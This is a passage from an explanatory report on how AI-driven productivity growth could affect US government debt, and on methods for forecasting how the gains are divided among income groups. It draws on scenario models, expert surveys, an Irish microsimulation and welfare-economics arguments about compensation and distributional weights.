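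The third scenario has the same debt as the second largely by assumption. About 3 million people are out of work or have left the labour force at any one time, but others work longer hours or become more skilled, so GDP does not change. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner did not estimate this scenario's debt separately, and they left out the additional benefits that people without jobs would claim. If nobody made up for the lost work, GDP would be lower and debt higher. Their shorter article, *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, makes the broader point that job losses can seriously harm workers without by themselves changing the government's budget outlook.

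In the fourth scenario, the increase in productivity growth is twice as large, and GDP is 35 per cent higher after 30 years. Yet debt is no lower than in the second scenario, because all the additional income goes to capital. If the richest fifth received that income as wages instead, debt would be another 45 points lower. That difference is larger than the whole budget gain in the first scenario, and it results only from whether people receive the income as wages or as returns on capital.

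### How heavily governments tax income from AI

This result depends on a rough estimate that the government collects 15 per cent of the additional capital income from AI. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of this income comes from new investment that only just covers its financing cost, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits. For the first half they use a tax rate of 10 per cent, an average based on CBO's estimates of about 6 per cent of the return on equipment and, after the next few years, about 21 per cent on buildings. For the second half they use 28 per cent, which combines corporate tax with some tax on shareholders. The average of the two rates is 19 per cent, which they lower to 15 to allow for tax evasion.

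The half-and-half split matters a lot, and nobody knows the right proportions. If all the income came from existing assets and unusually high profits, the rate would be 28 per cent before evasion and about 22 per cent after the same allowance. That would remove about two-thirds of the gap between 15 and 25.9 per cent. A few dominant AI companies with very high profits would bring in more tax per dollar than many competing firms that spend heavily on equipment and barely cover their costs. Aghion and Bunel worried about the effect of such dominance on growth, but it could hurt the budget less than the economy.

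Interest rates are also uncertain. CBO expects them to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth. If they did not rise at all in the first scenario, debt would be a further 12 points lower. AI could attract foreign money and hold rates down, or firms could borrow so much for data centres and power stations that rates rise further.

### The Yale Budget Lab's estimates

In May 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, modelled a shorter period, a five-year surge in which productivity grows by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 1.8 per cent over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that debt would reach 118 per cent of GDP in 2035 without the surge. With the surge and full employment, debt that year would be about 100 per cent of GDP, roughly its present level, and the deficit would be 3.7 per cent of GDP instead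 of 6.2 per cent.

However, most of the experts whose forecasts the Budget Lab used expect fewer people to work. If labour force participation falls and each displaced worker receives $5,500 a year, about what unemployment benefits now provide, debt reaches 108 per cent. If each receives $42,000, the average value of retirement benefits, debt reaches 112 per cent and only a third of the improvement remains.

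US government debt is lower with AI than without it, even with support of $42,000 per displaced worker, but it keeps rising even with support at today's modest level. These figures do not quite support the claim in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) that AI would solve the crisis only if the government abandons displaced workers. To hold debt steady, the economy would have to avoid large-scale displacement.

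In July the Budget Lab's John Iselin and Ryan Nunn examined how the division of income between labour and capital affects the revenue gained from AI growth. With slow AI growth, federal revenue in 2030 hardly changes. If GDP grows by 3.3 per cent a year and the labour share falls, revenue is $216 billion higher, about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO forecasts for that year. Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* describes the shift towards capital as roughly halving the revenue gain, which implies that the same growth would bring in about $430 billion extra if the labour share held steady.

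The loss of half the revenue matches the invented example above partly by coincidence, since the result depends on how far the labour share falls. Unequal growth reduces the revenue gain in the Yale estimates but increases it in the second scenario of Dynan and colleagues, because the two involve different kinds of inequality. Income moves from workers to owners in the Yale estimates, whereas in the second scenario it moves towards richer people while the split between wages and capital stays the same. Both could happen together, and a budget office could not work out the net effect on revenue from a single Gini coefficient.

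### If Congress responds to the disruption

All four scenarios of Dynan and colleagues leave laws unchanged while millions of people lose their jobs or fall behind. The projected budget improvements therefore assume that Congress does not respond to the disruption, although the economists expect it to face considerable pressure to do so. Elmendorf, who led CBO from 2009 to 2015, told the news service The Center Square that he had seen no sign that Congress was considering how AI would affect taxes and spending.

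History suggests that Congress would eventually spend more or cut taxes, as it did when the country became richer in the past. Over the past six decades, neither federal revenue nor the nondefence spending that Congress sets each year has shown a trend relative to GDP. If Congress responds the same way again, much of the 30-point saving on spending in the first scenario will not happen. Dynan and colleagues therefore say the improvement may be "at least partly illusory".

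The cost of a response depends on how many people need help. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, expect about 6 million fewer people to be working by 2036 in their more disruptive scenarios. These people would pay less tax and claim more support. At the Budget Lab's two levels of help, supporting 6 million people would cost $33 billion or $252 billion a year. The larger sum exceeds the $216 billion in extra revenue that the Budget Lab expects in 2030 with rapid growth, though that cost would come six years later, when AI would presumably bring in more revenue.

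Dynan and colleagues calculate that a universal payment of $15,000 a year per person would cost far more, at over $5 trillion, which is nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. They suggest starting instead with small programmes, such as wage insurance that replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A government could expand such a programme if the disruption proved severe.

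CBO's standard forecast has to assume current law because Congress uses it to judge what a change in the law would cost. But a reader who takes the forecast as a prediction assumes that voters will accept the distribution that comes with it.

### Interest rates and an unproven boom

Claims about an AI boom also affect arguments over interest rates. If workers produce more per hour, firms can raise pay and meet higher demand without raising prices, so the central bank can keep rates lower. Lawder and Cowan describe productivity gains from AI as central to the Trump administration's case for lower rates. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee for Federal Reserve chair, had adopted the same argument.

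CBO's forecast includes the opposite effect. CBO expects interest rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because of higher federal debt and partly because productivity will grow faster. When firms expect better returns on investment, they want to borrow more, and people who expect higher incomes save less. Both effects can occur, with rates held down while new capacity restrains prices and pushed up once investment and spending have caught up. A government that counted on both faster growth and lower rates would be leaving out the upward pressure that growth can put on rates.

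By the second half of 2026, inflation had weakened the case for interest rate cuts. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* puts inflation at 3.7 per cent in July and notes that financial markets expected two or three rate rises by mid-2027. The bank considers it unclear whether the recent productivity gains are a lasting benefit of AI or a temporary boost.

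US labour productivity has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022, compared with 1.3 per cent from 2013 to 2019. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, argues that the faster growth is temporary and attributes it to the end of *labour hoarding*. During the pandemic, many firms kept more staff than they needed because they feared they could not replace them. Output per worker rose as firms later reduced the surplus, but they can cut that surplus only once.

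Luck tested this in three ways, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. First, he broke down growth across the whole economy and found that slower growth in labour explained the entire acceleration in productivity. Capital also grew more slowly, although a large-scale move to AI should have required more of it. Second, he used a San Francisco Fed measure of TFP that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It rose by only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by 2.5 per cent. Third, he compared industries and found that those that had hoarded more labour had larger productivity gains, but none of six measures of AI use or exposure had a statistically significant relationship with productivity gains.

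The tests make it hard to credit AI with the whole acceleration, and they are consistent with the Federal Reserve Board's review, which found that most of the acceleration began before generative AI spread. They do not rule out some effect from AI, because a year of adjusted TFP data is noisy and a comparison of industries can miss a small effect, especially if firms in every industry use AI. The summary's finding of no broad change across industries also applies to 2024, before the much more capable systems of the past two years.

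Each 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, by the study's estimate. If the whole effect of reduced hoarding disappeared, the government would have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more. According to Huxiu's article, CBO mistook a pandemic adjustment for an effect of AI, but CBO attributes only 0.1 points of growth to AI, or about $300 billion by the same estimate. Most of the $2.2 trillion therefore depends on how fast productivity grows for other reasons.

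## Methods that forecast the distribution as well as the total

Every budget forecast that counts on growth from AI contains an assumption about who will receive that growth. Economists can replace the assumption with a forecast by modeling pay and profits separately, asking experts, or applying the expected changes to data from a household survey. Statisticians can later check the forecast by estimating how much of the actual growth went to each income group.

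### Scenarios for pay, profits and unemployment

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) follow the US economy to 2030 in three scenarios. Anthropic published the paper through its Anthropic Institute in September 2026. The economists do not present the scenarios as predictions or assign them probabilities.

The scenarios divide workers into two groups. The cognitive group, 62.4 per cent of employees, works in management, the professions, sales and offices. The other group is everyone else, from electricians to cleaners. AI affects only the cognitive group's tasks. Each scenario rests mainly on five assumptions: how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, how much it saves, how much of its use replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks it creates for people.

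Multiplying the first three by the labour share gives the gain in total factor productivity, much as in Acemoglu's formula. In the substantial scenario, the gain is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60, or about 3 per cent, where 0.45 is the saving per task on a logarithmic scale.

The other two assumptions largely determine how much of the income goes to workers. When AI takes over a task, the whole wage for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the firm saves very little. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12 per cent of the work that people used to do. It does three-quarters of that work alone, so workers lose 9 per cent of their tasks. New tasks replace a quarter of those, leaving a net loss of 6.75 per cent. Two smaller effects nearly cancel out. Work that still needs people becomes relatively expensive and takes a larger share of spending, but so does capital, because firms want more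 of it. The labour share therefore falls by a little over 6 per cent, from 60 to about 56 per cent of income.

Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to look for work in the other group of jobs. In normal times, job search outside a worker's own group is only 17 per cent as effective as search within it. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 per cent in the substantial scenario and 4 per cent in the extreme one. These lower figures are assumptions, because AI has not yet displaced enough workers to measure the effect. Pay in cognitive jobs also falls too slowly to keep everyone employed, closing only half of the remaining gap to the full-employment level each year.

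| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
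| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI adds $32 to every $100 that the economy would otherwise have produced in 2030. Owners of capital receive about $73 instead of $40, cognitive workers about $26 instead of $37, and other workers about $34 instead of $23. Workers as a whole therefore earn almost exactly what they would have without AI.

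Restoring cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues also give an example with the same AI capabilities and use as in the substantial scenario, but with more replacement of workers, no new tasks, slower re-employment and scarcer capital. GDP is still 7.2 per cent higher in that example, but restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 per cent of the gain.

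The results for workers depend heavily on how fast pay adjusts. If pay in the extreme scenario adjusts at once, cognitive workers earn 42 per cent less than without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of them are unemployed. If it adjusts very slowly, they earn 3 per cent more, but 24 per cent are unemployed. GDP is 37 per cent higher in the first case and 29 per cent higher in the second. A government would need to top up low pay in one and support millions of unemployed people in the other.

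The supply of capital matters just as much. In the extreme scenario, the average wage falls by 9 per cent if capital is hard to add and rises by 30 per cent if firms can get any amount at an unchanged return. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds to its return at a rate between these two cases, half the rate Moll and colleagues use for the long run.

Readers can use Anthropic's online tool *What will our economic future look like?* to enter their own assumptions. The economists also surveyed US adults and ran 3,259 respondents' answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent higher, but the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 per cent.

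The model still averages over most differences between workers. Chief executives, nurses and filing clerks are all in the cognitive group, and everyone in a group earns the same wage. Both groups start on the same wage, so a programmer who becomes a cleaner in the extreme scenario gets a raise. In past layoffs, workers who found new jobs typically earned 10 to 20 per cent less than before, according to research the economists cite. The large pay rise outside the cognitive group also depends on leaving out advances in robotics, and that omission is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030. Since the model has no households, regions or levels of skill, it cannot produce a median income or a Gini coefficient.

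### Asking experts for conditional forecasts

Experts can forecast outcomes that a model leaves out. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate track records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

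Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and in the rapid scenario it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 per cent. Respondents then forecast economic outcomes as they expected them, and again assuming each scenario came true.

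Three of the questions bear directly on distribution. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050.

| | Latest figure | Economists' actual expectation | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Richest tenth's share of wealth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

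If AI advances rapidly, the AI experts expect faster growth than the economists do but a lower median income. Someone who saw only the growth forecasts would think the AI experts were more optimistic about living standards.

The economists also expect rapid AI to raise median household income much less than GDP. Their growth forecasts imply that GDP in 2050 would be 25 per cent higher with rapid AI than in the future they expect, while their forecast for median household income is 7 per cent higher.

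These median forecasts are very uncertain. The economists' forecasts of median income in 2050 have a standard deviation of about $16,000, twice the $8,000 difference between the slow and rapid scenarios. For GDP growth in 2030, more than 80 per cent of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, and the rest from disagreement between them.

Respondents also judged six policies. Among economists, 72 per cent supported retraining but only 14 per cent supported a job guarantee, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Thirty-seven per cent of economists and 48 per cent of the public supported a basic income of $1,000 a month. The two groups' growth forecasts differ too little to explain these gaps.

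The survey is less helpful on whether such policies would share out the gains, because respondents estimated each policy's effect on GDP growth and labour force participation but not on median income or inequality. Economists expected the basic income to leave growth unchanged and to lower participation by two percentage points. Their estimates therefore include a drawback of the policy but not its effect on the distribution of income, which is its main purpose.

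Only about 3 per cent of the invited experts completed the survey. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but people who agree to spend eight hours on forecasts about AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Respondents also saw historical data while answering, which may have made their forecasts closer to past figures. Another panel in February 2026 gave rapid AI progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts.

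### Applying the changes to real households

*Microsimulation* means applying an economic change or a tax rule to each household in a survey and adding up the results. Governments already use it to work out who would gain and lose from a budget. Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, applied it to AI in a joint project of Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute and its Department of Finance. Their central scenario works like this:

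1. They take three changes from earlier research. Seven per cent of jobs disappear, pay rises by 2.6 per cent for everyone who still has a job, and the return on capital rises by 0.4 percentage points.
2. They divide the job losses among 39 groups of occupations according to exposure to AI, after allowing for complementarity. Keyboard clerks lose 18 per cent of their jobs, IT professionals 13.7 per cent and building workers 0.6 per cent.
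3. They choose people at random from each group in a national household survey and treat them as unemployed. They repeat this 50 times and average the results.
4. They raise the pay of the remaining workers, with larger rises in jobs that AI complements, and increase income from interest, dividends and similar investments.
5. They recalculate each household's taxes and benefits under the rules for 2025.

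Doorley and colleagues forecast no job losses among health professionals, although Korinek and colleagues put health professionals and clerks in the same group. The forecast of zero is partly an artefact of the method, which sets exposure to zero for the least exposed occupation and measures the others relative to it.

| | Low-income households | High-income households |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose their jobs | 0.7 to 0.8% (poorest two tenths) | 5.1 to 5.3% (richest two tenths) |
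| Pay of those who keep their jobs | +2.2 to 2.6% | +2.7% |
| Income from capital | About +2% | Almost +30% (richest tenth) |
| Income before taxes and benefits, as a share of disposable income | −1% (poorest tenth) | −6% (second-richest tenth) |
| Part of the loss that taxes and benefits absorb | Almost all | About half |

Households in the second-richest tenth are left with about 3 per cent less to spend. The richest tenth loses slightly less before taxes and benefits, because it owns most of the capital.

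Inequality rises even though high-income households lose most. In a simple example of how this can happen, five households have an income of 20 and five have 60. One of the richer households loses its job and drops to 15, while the other nine gain 2 per cent. The five that started poorer gain 2 per cent and the five that started richer lose an average of 13 per cent, so inequality appears to fall. But the Gini coefficient rises from 25.0 to 28.4 points, because one household has fallen from the top half to the bottom. Even a table of income changes by tenth can therefore mislead if it ranks households only by their starting income.

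Doorley and colleagues repeated the exercise with job losses of up to 10 per cent and pay rises of up to 5 per cent. The Gini coefficient rises in every case, by between 0.3 and 1.2 points. In some cases, moderate job losses and pay rises offset each other and average household income does not change. The change in net revenue from income tax, social security and welfare ranges from a gain of 14 per cent to a loss of nearly a quarter.

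The main weakness is that the three changes do not have to add up to a forecast of GDP. Employers stop paying 7 per cent of their workers, but the simulation allocates only part of the saving. A full economic model would have to account for the rest. Average household income falls in the central scenario partly because the simulation leaves this money out.

The estimated gain for owners of capital depends on the assumed rate of return. Doorley and colleagues assume that investments earned 1.005 per cent, the average rate on longer-term deposits in 2022, so an additional 0.4 percentage points increases this income by 40 per cent. If the investments had earned 5 per cent, the same addition would increase it by only 8 per cent. The estimate could also be too low, because the household survey misses much of the income of the richest 1 per cent, and owners of technology shares could gain far more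 than savers.

The simulation describes incomes about a year after the job losses, when nobody has found new work. Results can look very different if people change jobs. *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, an article from the research institute RFBerlin, describes a model in which language models raise real income by 8.7 per cent and people who did not finish high school are among those who gain most. Real wages rise in every occupation as workers move towards jobs such as mechanics and transport. The effects would be more unequal if changing jobs were harder, so the two results may partly describe earlier and later stages of the same change.

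### Dividing measured growth among income groups

*Distributional national accounts* divide all national income, including profits, among people, and the growth rates of the income groups are consistent with growth in the total. Statisticians compile them after the fact, so forecasts can be checked against them. *Distributional National Accounts* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2018) combines tax records, surveys and national accounts to do this for the United States back to 1913, both before and after taxes and benefits.

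A forecaster can use the same rule in advance. If national income grows by 2.5 per cent, and the richest fifth starts with half of that income and gains 3.5 per cent, the other four-fifths can gain only 1.5 per cent on average. This check would have revealed the missing money in the Irish simulation.

National income is GDP minus the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, plus net income from abroad. If AI leads firms to buy computers that wear out quickly, GDP could grow faster than the income available to distribute.

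Scoring a forecast requires timely data. Equitable Growth's *More frequent disaggregated data on U.S. income inequality would improve economic research* criticises the official US series for appearing only once a year and two years late. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has since shortened the wait with an early estimate, and on 16 June 2026 it published income growth by quintile for 2025. Blanchet, Saez and Zucman (2023) combine public data to estimate growth by social group as soon as the quarterly national accounts come out, and they tested the method on data back to 1976.

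A common way to score a forecast range is to add its width to a penalty for missing the outcome, so lower scores are better. For a range that should contain the outcome eight times out of ten, the penalty is ten times the distance by which it misses. Equitable Growth reported that the income of the poorest fifth rose 1.5 per cent in 2025. A forecaster who had predicted a rise of 1.0 to 2.5 per cent would score 1.5, the width of the range. One who had predicted 2.0 to 2.6 per cent would score 0.6 + 10 × 0.5, or 5.6. Comparing scores over several years would distinguish forecasters who understood the distribution from those who were right only about the total.

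Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what actually happened. Nobody can directly score a claim that AI will add 2 per cent to the income of the poorest fifth of Americans in 2030, because that would require knowing what their income would have been without AI.

Researchers also disagree about how income was distributed in the past. Center for Jobs' *How Different Studies Measure Income Inequality in the US* (2026) cites an influential finding from 2003 that the richest tenth took 91 per cent of US income growth between 1979 and 2002. Later researchers used other methods and got different results. A forecaster should therefore name in advance the data series that will be used to score the forecast.

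### A table to publish beside the GDP forecast

A forecaster could combine these methods by taking employment, pay and profits from a scenario model, applying them to households with a microsimulation, and using an expert survey to judge how likely each scenario is. The distributional accounts would provide the baseline data and, later, the actual outcomes to compare with the forecast.

The example forecast below is for the United States in 2030. It uses published figures where they exist, and British figures for the income groups. The first two ranges should contain the outcome about eight times out of ten, while the others only show the spread across different scenarios.

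| Entry | Central figure | Range | Basis | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.5% | 1.0 to 4.0% | *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists | Good |
| Median household income | $84,000 | $70,000 to $97,000 | The same | Fair for the total, weak for AI's part |
| Labour share | 54% | 52 to 55% | The same | Fair, but the range is too narrow |
| Income of the poorest fifth, effect of AI | None | −2 to +2% | IMF household model, low earners in Britain | Scenarios only |
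| Income of the middle three fifths, effect of AI | None | None | – | Possible with a microsimulation |
| Income of the richest fifth, effect of AI | None | +8 to +14% | IMF household model, high earners in Britain | Scenarios only |
| Gap in income growth between regions | None | None | – | Guesswork |
| People worse off because of AI | None | 0.2 to 13.5 million more unemployed | Korinek and colleagues | Guesswork beyond unemployment |

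The median income range comes from the standard deviation of the economists' forecasts for 2030, about $10,600, assuming the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped. The range is wide mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, since the forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress are only $4,000 apart.

The range for the labour share runs from the economists' forecast for rapid AI to their forecast for slow AI. This range is too narrow because it leaves out the extreme scenario, in which the share falls by 15 percentage points. The level of the labour share depends on how it is defined, so a forecaster should publish the expected change as well as the level.

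The figures for the poorest and richest fifths are stand-ins that describe British low and high earners after the economy has fully adjusted, which may take decades. A budget office with its own microsimulation could replace them and fill in the middle fifths, but only as scenarios. A single central estimate would imply too much certainty, because the published models disagree about whether low earners gain or lose.

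The available figures, such as those of Filippucci and colleagues, compare whole countries rather than regions. A forecaster could apply the OECD's formula to each region, but that would give only output. Nobody has combined it with ownership, commuting and migration in a tested forecast of residents' income, so a number in this row would be a guess.

The number of people worse off is the least reliable figure. In a labour force of about 167 million, unemployment rises by some 0.2 million people in the modest scenario, 1.3 million in the substantial one and 13.5 million in the extreme one. Workers who keep their jobs can also be worse off. In the substantial scenario, cognitive workers earn 0.3 per cent less than they would without AI, which adds about 96 million people to the count. If pay adjusts a little more slowly, they earn 0.7 per cent more than they would without AI, and the count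 includes only the additional unemployed, about 1.8 million people. GDP is about 8 per cent higher in both cases.

The count swings so widely because everyone in a group has the same wage and crosses the line together. It would be steadier if it included only people who lose more than, say, 5 per cent of their disposable income. Producing that count would require a microsimulation that follows displaced workers into their next jobs, but the Irish study stops before they find one.

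## Whether policy should weigh gains by who receives them

A government with a forecast for each income group would still have to decide whether a pound gained by a poor household counts for more than a pound gained by a rich one. A serious case for judging AI policy by total income alone rests on the claims that winners could compensate losers, that taxes redistribute income more cheaply than other policies do, and that forecasts by group are too uncertain to act on.

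### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod argued that the community's gain from the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, exceeded the landlords' losses only if one treated everybody affected as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists needed no such comparison, as the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts. He counted a change as an improvement if the gainers could more than compensate the losers. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, built a general theory on this idea, now known as the Kaldor-Hicks test.

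Take again the five people who earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. Suppose AI raises the richest person's income by 21.5 and lowers the poorest person's by 1.5, so that total income grows by 20, or 10 per cent. The richest person could give the poorest 1.5 and still be 20 better off, so the change passes the test even if no money is handed over. An economist can recommend it without judging how much the poorest person's loss matters. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, considers it best to treat this as a test of economic efficiency, which is narrower than a test of whether society is better off.

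Hicks knew that past reforms had usually gone through without compensation, and that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with some way of compensating the losers, though he did not think they should always receive compensation. According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), Vilfredo Pareto had taken a stricter view in 1894, arguing that compensation should count in economic policy only if somebody actually pays it.

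A common argument for not compensating people who lose from a change is that they will gain from the next one. This is plausible when losses are small, brief and scattered. It is less plausible for a bookkeeper in a town where the main office has closed, or for the displaced American workers who typically earned 10 to 20 per cent less in their next job.

Another defence is that the losers should have allowed for the risk. In a footnote, Hicks called this "probably a decisive consideration" for inventions, which would include AI. The argument fits shareholders, who can spread their money over many firms, better than clerks, who cannot diversify their careers that way. A clerk who trained in 2010 also had little reason to expect ChatGPT.

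The taxes that pay for compensation can also discourage work and investment. Hicks wanted economists to subtract this loss from a reform's gains, and expected it to rule out many reforms with small gains. It could rule out some AI gains too. In one example by Korinek and colleagues, restoring cognitive workers' income takes 84 per cent of the increase in GDP. If each dollar of compensation destroyed more than 19 cents of output, the winners could not pay it and still be better off. The capital tax in the IMF's household model destroys far more than 19 cents per dollar.

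### Leaving redistribution to the tax system

In *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) argue that governments should choose programmes by their total benefit and redistribute only through taxes. Suppose two AI programmes cost the same. Programme A is worth £40 million to low earners and £60 million to high earners, while programme B is worth £20 million and £90 million. A government that cares about low earners might choose A, but it could instead choose B, cut low earners' taxes by £20 million and raise high earners' taxes by £30 million. Both groups would then be as well off as under A, and the government would have £10 million left over.

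Hylland and Zeckhauser argue that the higher taxes accompanying programme B discourage work no more than programme A does. A benefit that shrinks as income rises reduces the reward for earning more, just as a tax does. Since B and its tax changes leave people at every income with the same amount as A would, nobody has a reason to work more or less under one than under the other.

Kaplow (2020), in *A Unified Perspective on Efficiency, Redistribution, and Public Policy*, extends this reasoning to regulation, public goods and other reforms by splitting each one into two parts:

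*reform + planned tax change = (reform + offsetting tax change) + (planned tax change − offsetting tax change)*

The offsetting tax change leaves people at every income level as well off as before the reform. Suppose a subsidy for AI adoption costs the government £5 billion, benefits high earners by £10 billion and harms low earners by £2 billion. The government raises high earners' taxes by £10 billion and cuts low earners' taxes by £2 billion. It has £3 billion left after paying for the subsidy, so the reform is efficient. Everything in the second bracket is redistribution, and people who disagree about redistribution can still agree on the subsidy. The argument holds even if the existing tax system is far from ideal.

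It does require that people with the same income gain or lose the same amount, and AI is likely to break this condition. Suppose a clerk and an electrician each earn £30,000, and AI lowers the clerk's income by £5,000 and raises the electrician's by £1,000. An income tax then treats the clerk like anyone else who earns £25,000, including people AI has not affected. Hylland and Zeckhauser accept that a government may in that case prefer a smaller total benefit if it is spread more evenly within each income group.

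This exception does not always favour programmes for the poor. In one of their examples, every available programme reaches only half the people at each income level. The government should choose the programme that mainly benefits the rich, because they can more easily bear the risk of missing out, and help the poor through taxes. For AI, the exception is a stronger argument for insuring workers against displacement than for favouring low earners in every programme.

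*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) examines a related exception for policies such as price controls and subsidised goods. In the standard theory, people differ only in how much they can earn, and an income tax is enough for redistribution however much weight the government gives to the poor. In the paper's model, people also differ in what they want to buy. Governments should still leave markets alone if these tastes meet certain conditions, but otherwise intervention can be justified.

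Politics is a bigger obstacle to separating growth from redistribution. Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that a government sets taxes and programmes in a single decision. They acknowledge that real governments decide one thing at a time, and that if the decisions were completely independent, people with distributional aims should pursue them through both taxes and programmes. Kaplow largely sets aside political and administrative problems. Separating growth from redistribution is therefore good advice for a government that will also change its taxes, but Britain's AI strategy came without a matching tax change.

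### Whether forecasts by group are too uncertain to use

Published models disagree about whether low earners gain or lose, so a minister who redirected money because of a single forecast could do harm. But the total gain is also very uncertain. Aghion and Bunel's estimates alone run from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Using only the total also means assuming how the gain is divided, usually that everyone's income rises by the same proportion, and the evidence for that assumption is no better than the evidence for forecasts of who gains.

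Officials can publish a range of possible outcomes for each group and look for policies that work across that range. Where low earners could either gain or lose, for example, wage insurance would cost little if the losses never came, while a permanent cut in their taxes would cost the same either way.

### How distributional weights work

A *distributional weight* is a multiplier that counts a pound for more when it goes to a poorer person. The usual formula is:

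*weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^power*

With a power of zero, every pound counts equally. A higher power gives more weight to a pound that goes to a poor person. The table uses a power of 1.3 to weight a 10 per cent gain for each of the five people, whose median income is 30.

| Income | Weight | Gain | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.17 | 1 | 4.17 |
| 20 | 1.69 | 2 | 3.39 |
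| 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 10 | 2.09 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **15.4** |

If the richest person receives all 20, the weighted gain is 20 × 0.21, or about 4.2. Total income grows by the same amount in both cases, but the weighted gain is nearly four times as large when the 20 is shared.

The comparison depends heavily on the power. The last column of the next table shows how much growth for everyone would be worth as much as 10 per cent growth that went entirely to the richest person.

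| Power | Gain of 20 to the richest | 10% for everyone | Equally valuable growth for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 6.8% |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 4.0% |
| 1.3 | 4.2 | 15.4 | 2.7% |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 16.1 | 2.0% |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 19.7 | 0.9% |

A power of zero gives ordinary GDP growth. A power of one weights everyone's percentage growth equally, as the "democratic" measure does. The 4 per cent in that row is therefore the average of the five growth rates. With a power above one, a 1 per cent rise for a poor person counts for more than a 1 per cent rise for a rich one.

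The power can also determine whether a change counts as an improvement. When the richest person gains 21.5 and the poorest loses 1.5, the weighted total is +2.0 at a power of 1.0 and −1.8 at a power of 1.3. It becomes negative above a power of about 1.16. The change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test at any power because that test uses no weights.

Weights also magnify the uncertainty about low earners. If the IMF's British results are applied only to the people earning 10 and 100, their incomes rise by 2 and 14 per cent in the favourable scenario. In the less favourable one, the lower income falls by 2 per cent and the higher rises by 8 per cent. Their combined gain is therefore 45 per cent smaller in the less favourable scenario without weights, and 78 per cent smaller with a power of 1.3. Much of the weighted drop comes from the low earner's small gain becoming a small loss.

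The formula is accurate only for small changes, because the weight falls as a person's income rises. If every extra pound had the starting weight of 4.17, tripling the poorest person's income from 10 to 30 would count as a gain of 83. Allowing for the falling weight reduces that to 39.

### Official practice in Britain and the United States

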